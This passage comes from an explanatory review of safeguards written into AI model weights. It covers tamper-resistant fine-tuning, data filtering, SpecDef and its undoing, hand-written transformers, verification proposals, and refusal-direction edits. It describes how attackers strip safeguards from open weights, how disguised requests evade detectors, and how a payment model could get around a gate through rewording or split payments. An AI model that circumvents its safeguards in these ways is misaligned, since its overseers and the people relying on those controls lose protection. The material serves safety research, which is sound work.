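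Tampering could raise every model's harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. About 8 points of this drop came from not following the required answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Larger models were no more resistant in smaller tests, where models with 32 and 70 billion weights reached harmfulness scores of 0.88 and 0.93.

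Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defenses on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some helped against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data with only 2% harmful examples. With its settings tuned for this attack, one defense, Booster, lowered Qwen3 8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense might prevent some accidental damage, such as the weakening of refusals by harmless fine-tuning.

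Developers tend to test their own defenses too gently. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers often report that defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while even the best last only several hundred when others test them.

### Leaving knowledge out

Most safeguards suppress an ability that the model still has. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent the ability from forming by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. Their method is a useful comparison to writing weights by hand because it adds no part that an attacker could find and delete.

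Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A fast filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training set. Another used a small language model to check some of them and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and didn't measurably affect the models' unrelated abilities.

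The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards in the comparison withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the other safeguards but didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the same topics to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect the false documents taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

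A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt, and none of the defenses tested withstood a combination of attacks. Filtering also suits only harms that depend on rare knowledge. Removing text about lies or money from the training data, for example, can't teach a model to be honest or to respect a spending limit.

### Reshaping the weights so that training breaks

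*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecDef, a method for calculating weight changes that make further training unstable without changing what the model computes.

The idea works even for a single weight. Suppose a network multiplies a signal by 2. It could instead multiply by 20,000 and then by 0.0001, with the same result. But if training raises the second number by just 0.00001, the product rises from 2 to 2.2. The same change to the original weight would have produced 2.00001. Only extremely small training steps would keep the product close to 2, and steps that small have almost no effect on the rest of the network.

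SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a weight matrix by a factor α and adds a layer that compensates exactly. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. Treating ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights takes less than 15 seconds. The model's scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most about one point, even when α was a billion.

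Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with earlier safeguards by retraining each model on WMDP biology questions at up to five learning rates. Each run stopped after 510 steps, or earlier if the model passed 60% accuracy or broke down. They applied SpecDef to a model that had already been made to forget the subject with a method called ELM.

| Model | Accuracy before retraining | Result of retraining |
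|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | Passed 60% at all five rates, in 10 to 93 steps |
| ELM | 20% | Passed 60% at all five rates, in 20 to 120 steps |
| TAR | 29% | Passed 60% at four of five rates, in 66 to 126 steps |
| Filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues | 41% | Passed 60% at one of two rates, in about 126 steps |
| ELM with SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 20% | Broke down at all five rates, in about 10 steps |

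O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 10,000 steps comes from a test that measures something different, so it is not directly comparable with the result for the filtered model, which looks much worse. Rosati and colleagues used questions from one benchmark for both retraining and testing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that benchmark, so they removed questions that a model could guess without knowing the subject. Some of the apparent relearning in Rosati and colleagues' test may therefore be the model getting better at guessing.

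A broken model counts as a success for SpecDef, since an opponent wants a model that works. SpecDef therefore blocks all fine-tuning, including harmless fine-tuning, which is a main reason for publishing weights. Compressing the weights to a coarser number format also broke the protected model. If the multiplier α is too small, SpecDef can speed up relearning. At one learning rate, a model with 20 billion weights relearned in about 16 steps with α at 1,000, compared with 580 steps without SpecDef, although at least one of the runs broke down.

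### The cost of undoing it

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an opponent who understands their method can make the model trainable again by making it larger. If the largest singular value is M, making the model about k times as large can reduce that value to the k-th root of M. For example, a model about three times as large can reduce a largest singular value of one million to 100.

This held in a test on a model with 360 million weights after SpecDef was applied to all its layers. Undoing the protection required a model with about 4 times as many weights when α was 100,000, 6 times as many when it was a million, and 10 times as many when it was 10 million. In the last case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The defender can raise α a hundredfold with almost no extra effort, but this makes the opponent's model only about two and a half times larger.

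Any defense that relies only on slowing training has the same weakness as SpecDef, because under standard assumptions about the network and its data, only the weight matrices can slow training without limit while leaving the network's behavior unchanged. Rosati and colleagues recommend such defenses for preventing accidents and for discouraging people with little skill or money, but not for stopping a determined opponent.

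### Who knows what to look for

Backdoors and safeguards can use similar circuits, but secrecy helps only the backdoor. An owner who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no reason to search for it, and can't train it away without examples of the trigger. Even a suspicious owner can't easily tell whether a repair has worked, because the network also behaved normally before the repair.

Someone who wants to remove a safeguard can read the paper that describes it and test each attempt with a request the model used to refuse. Obfuscation might hide where the safeguard is, but it wouldn't prevent this test. The attacker also needs to succeed only once, since anyone can then copy the altered weights.

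The difference in durability between the signature backdoor and TAR is weak evidence about whether written weights last longer than trained ones, because the two face different threats. The backdoor has to survive retraining by an owner who doesn't know what to change, while TAR has to survive people who are trying to remove it. A written safeguard in a public model would also face people trying to remove it, and its sparse, orderly weights could make it easier to find than a trained one.

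A developer who keeps the weights private can preserve a written safeguard much more easily, because it has to survive only the developer's own training. The developer can freeze the safeguard's weights during that training or restore them afterward, but would still have to check that training hasn't changed the signals the safeguard reads or caused the rest of the network to bypass it.

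## Proposals to make AI systems safe with hand-written weights

The most direct proposal is to write a language model by hand, so that people know exactly how it interprets each sentence. Other researchers would still use trained networks, but prove that the network or the system around it meets a specification.

### A transformer with hand-written grammar

*Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues for writing all of a model's weights by hand. Its author, who posts as MadHatter, set the weights of small networks for translating English into French (on about 150 sentences), judging whether a sentence is grammatical (on a couple of hundred), and rating the sentiment of short reviews. The argument for safety is that people can give an AI system almost any instruction in words, and someone who understood the system's language processing in full detail could predict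 how it would misunderstand those instructions.

The grammar network gives each word a vector with a separate dimension for each property. The vector for "cat" has a 1 in the dimensions for "noun", "singular" and the meaning "cat". Attention heads then apply the rules of grammar. One head checks whether an adjective has a noun to describe. The query for "red" matches the keys of nouns, and if there is a noun, the head adds the mark "licensed" to the vector for "red". "Red" gets the mark in "She saw a red apple" but shouldn't in "She saw a red", so later layers can reject the second sentence.

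Even this small example contains a mistake. The author calculates a mark of 0 for "red" in the second sentence, but a head's attention weights must sum to 1. Since no key matches, "red" attends equally to all six tokens, including the start and end markers. Two of the six ("saw" and "red") carry the mark, so "red" receives 1/3. The example leaves out word position, but the full design steers the attention of "red" toward the next token, which should bring the value close to 0.

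The rule also needs exceptions for sentences such as "The apple is red", which is grammatical although no noun follows "red". The program for the grammar network already has 1,800 lines, and the author estimates that competing with a trained transformer of similar size might take several person-years. The author also warns against trusting scores on sentences that the programmer has already studied, because the programmer can add a rule for each failure.

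One commenter objects that people have tried to process language with hand-made rules for decades, and that the field has concluded that some learning from data is necessary. Putting the same rules into weights inherits the same problem. The author doesn't dispute the history and suggests several ways to add learning:

- Start ordinary training from the hand-written weights plus some noise. The author concedes that this wouldn't really help with interpretability or alignment.
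- Keep the written structure and learn only the vectors for word meanings.
- Use a little gradient descent to suggest new rules, then write them in by hand.
- Start from a trained transformer and replace its parts with written rules, one at a time.

The last idea keeps the model useful while people work on it, and a little evidence suggests that it is feasible. Another commenter on *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* reports that hand-written curve detectors in InceptionV1 recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost by deleting the original ones. A reader of the author's earlier post, *Teaser*, reports hand-writing weights that chose the best move in a simple grid game, then finding that gradient descent learned a very different algorithm.

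Language models could now do much of the work that would have taken person-years. Another obstacle is that language is full of distinctions people recognize but can't state precisely, just as they can recognize a handwritten 9 but can't precisely describe its shape.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much broader program with three components. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can also prove a limit on the probability of failure.

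They argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced that rate to below 0.4%.

The guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

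The program does not require anyone to write weights by hand. Nobody has to understand how the network works, as long as the verifier can check what it does. One suggestion is to replace a network, or its most important parts, with ordinary software that existing tools can verify. An AI system could write that software directly or extract it from a trained network, much as Astra turned its Breakout network into Python.

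Critics doubt that such proofs can cover the systems people worry about most. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that a proof concerns a simplified picture of the world. The guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, covered its software but not the landing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds also considers even a model with a few billion weights far too large for verification tools. Proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are, in Hatfield-Dodds's view, irrelevant. Rounding did limit Sah's proof about carries.

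Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be useful without being exact if its errors are on the cautious side. For example, one could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't approve a dangerous virus. During operation, a monitor could compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup controller if they diverge.

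The program's defenders and critics largely agree about language models. Ammann concedes that the approach isn't promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify what is safe. The approach suits areas that science already describes well, such as power grids and supply chains.

The program has since moved further from the internals of AI models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a version of it called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the program stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI because general models were improving faster than expected. Ammann reports in the program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went to tools for modeling and verification instead. Ammann also thinks countries are less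 likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. The proofs there concern ordinary programs, but the tools should eventually also cover neural networks that control physical systems.

### Short proofs about trained weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove claims about the weights of trained models. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can find each model's exact accuracy by running all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, but this quickly becomes impossible for larger models.

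An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. These transformers give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, and copy the number that gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A shorter proof can therefore check only sequences with at most three different numbers and make worst-case assumptions about the rest.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of calculations |
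|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the network's parts separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

A mistaken explanation makes the bound weaker but can't lead to a false guarantee, because the bound holds whatever the weights are. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is.

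The main obstacle is that trained weights contain small irregularities that nobody can explain, so a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. If ten parts each add an error of up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a total error of 1, even though ten independent errors of that size would typically add up to about 0.3. Gross and colleagues found that these allowances can quickly make a guarantee too weak to be useful.

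Hand-written weights should avoid much of this difficulty, since their author can explain each one. Sah's proof about carries is short for that reason. But so far people have successfully written complete networks by hand only for tasks they could also have written an ordinary program to do.

A bound on average accuracy is also too weak for a safety rule, because an attacker needs only one input that the model gets wrong. The 95.3% guarantee allows wrong answers on about 787,000 inputs.

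### A rule written into a payment assistant

Instead of writing or verifying a whole model, a developer could add one written constraint to a trained model. Suppose a language model handles a company's payments, and the developer wants to make sure that it never approves a payment above $1,000 without a valid signature. A small circuit could compute a signal g that is 1 when a payment would break this rule and 0 otherwise. It would then change the model's score s for the word "approve":

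s → s − Bg

If B is larger than any lead that "approve" can have over the other words, the model never ranks "approve" first when g is 1. The calculation needs only a threshold and a logical AND, so proving it correct is much easier than proving anything about the rest of the model. The company is safe from such payments, however, only if four conditions hold:

- People can state the rule exactly.
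- The circuit receives correct inputs.
- The rest of the network can't get around the circuit's output.
- Nobody removes the circuit.

Removal is mainly a danger when the weights are public, since anyone who finds the circuit can set B to 0. The other conditions can fail even if nobody changes the weights.

### Can people write down what honesty is?

The payment rule is easy to state, but many of the most important AI safety goals are not. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world. A rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A rule against lying has the same problems.

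A simpler stand-in for the real goal may work until a capable system optimizes for it. For instance, a rule against contradicting an encyclopedia would stop many lies, but a model could still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention.

Exact definitions also have drawbacks. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. They prove that, under their definitions, no system can at once be safe, trusted (assumed to be safe) and an artificial general intelligence (always matching or exceeding human ability). Their definition of safety also differs from honesty, since an honest person can be wrong and a dishonest one can mislead with true statements.

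People can probably specify more than these examples suggest. A developer can write narrow rules such as "Never report that a test passed if the log records a failure", which covers one important kind of dishonesty exactly. A rule can also be stricter than necessary. A system can have a clear safety requirement even when its parts don't. For example, an engineer doesn't need to define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image to state that a self-driving car must not hit anyone.

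Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI could help by finding cases where two proposed definitions conflict. They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should aim for, so the difficulty of writing one isn't unique to proofs.

Developers could also write the logic by hand and have a network learn the difficult concepts from examples. For instance, the rule could be "If the detector finds a lie, block the answer", with a trained network as the detector. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and learns the constraints themselves from data, because they are complex and depend on context. With either approach, developers can use a rule about honesty without defining honesty, but the guarantee no longer covers whether the system recognizes a lie.

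### A perfect gate with an imperfect detector

Suppose a hand-written gate always refuses when a trained detector marks a request as harmful, and the detector catches 99% of harmful requests. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the detector misses 100, and the gate lets them through. The proof that the gate works is still correct, but the system is no more reliable than the detector.

Attackers can also retry with different wordings. If each wording has an independent 1% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

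| Harmful requests the detector catches | Let through, out of 10,000 | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 1% |

Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do much better than this. A more sensitive detector would help, but it would also block more harmless requests. If 1% of harmless requests set it off, the gate would refuse 10,000 out of every million.

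Edits to existing safety mechanisms have the same limit. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for the parts of six language models that produce refusals by comparing pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as requests to make a "bomb" and a "model". Some attention heads respond to the harmful word, and other heads and neurons later turn that signal into a refusal. Switching off the detecting heads weakened the refusing ones.

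They then multiplied the output weights of all these parts by constants greater than 1, without any training. Under an attack that adds specially chosen text to harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7%. This is a large improvement for such a simple edit, but about 30% of attacks would still succeed. Multiplying a detector's signal can't help when a disguised request produces no signal.

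Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, instead push the model toward refusal on almost every input. They compute a refusal direction ŝ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W → W + αŝw̄ᵀ

Here α sets the strength of the edit and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄·x)ŝ to the output. Since w̄·x is the average of the entries of Wx, the added vector doesn't depend directly on whether the request is harmful, and it points away from refusal when that average is negative.

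The edit still worked well on plain requests. Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate on harmful instructions rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, and the model still answered 97.7% of harmless ones. On a collection of disguised harmful requests, however, attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time, down from 89.4%, as judged by a different classifier. A detector that catches 99% of ordinary harmful requests can therefore catch far fewer of the ones attackers actually send.

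The payment circuit has a milder version of the problem. It has to find the amount in a text, where it may be written as "$1,200", "twelve hundred dollars" or "the same as last month". Only tests can show how reliably it does this, as with how Sah's calculator recognizes equations.

### Getting around the gate

If the circuit writes to the residual stream in the middle of the network, later layers can cancel its signal. Changing the final scores prevents this, because no layer comes afterward.

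But the rule concerns payments, and the circuit controls only the word "approve". The model might write "authorized" or "go ahead", or run a program that sends the money. It could also approve two payments of $600. The model could break the rule in some of these ways without intending to. For example, the language model around Sah's calculator sometimes made a correct answer wrong by adding a digit.

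Further training can make the model bypass the circuit more often. If the company rewards the model for completing payments quickly, gradient descent may reinforce any wording that gets past the circuit, even if the circuit's weights stay frozen.

A developer could block each known route, but proving that no others remain requires a description of everything the model's outputs can cause. Dalrymple and colleagues include a world model for this reason. Without one, a proof can relate the model's inputs to its outputs, but not to the effects of those outputs.

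### The same rule in ordinary software

The company could instead put the rule in its payment system:

```
if amount > 1000 and not signature_valid:
    reject(payment)
```

An accountant could check these two lines. The program reads the amount from the payment order instead of inferring it from a conversation, and it can check a digital signature exactly. If every payment must go through this check, the model's choice of words doesn't matter. The rule also keeps working when the company retrains or replaces the model. Two payments of $600 would still get through, so the company would need a better rule. But it could change the program without risking damage to the model.

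This kind of outside control is an established technique. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes "shields" that check an AI agent's actions and intervene if necessary. A shield can guarantee that the agent's actions meet a formal specification, whereas penalizing bad actions during training only encourages good behavior. However, checking each action may take substantially more computation.

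Ordinary programs also outperformed hand-written weights in the arithmetic and Breakout experiments. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verification can make general AI safe, but likewise recommends explicit software wherever it performs as well as machine learning.

Software outside the model still needs a detector to enforce a rule about something like honesty. A program that blocks lies would need a trained network to recognize them, and if that network caught 99% of lies, the program would also miss 100 out of every 10,000.

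A rule in the weights comes with the model, which is its main advantage over outside code. People who download an open-weight model can run it without the developer's other software, but a rule in the weights applies until someone removes it. It protects against carelessness more than against determined misuse. As Sah argued for the calculator, a rule in the weights also works where outside code can't run.

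A circuit in the weights can also use signals that never appear in the text, such as a direction in the model's activations that indicates a harmful request, and can act on them before the model writes anything. However, someone who runs the model on their own computers can pass the same signals to an outside program, so using them doesn't by itself require changing any weights.
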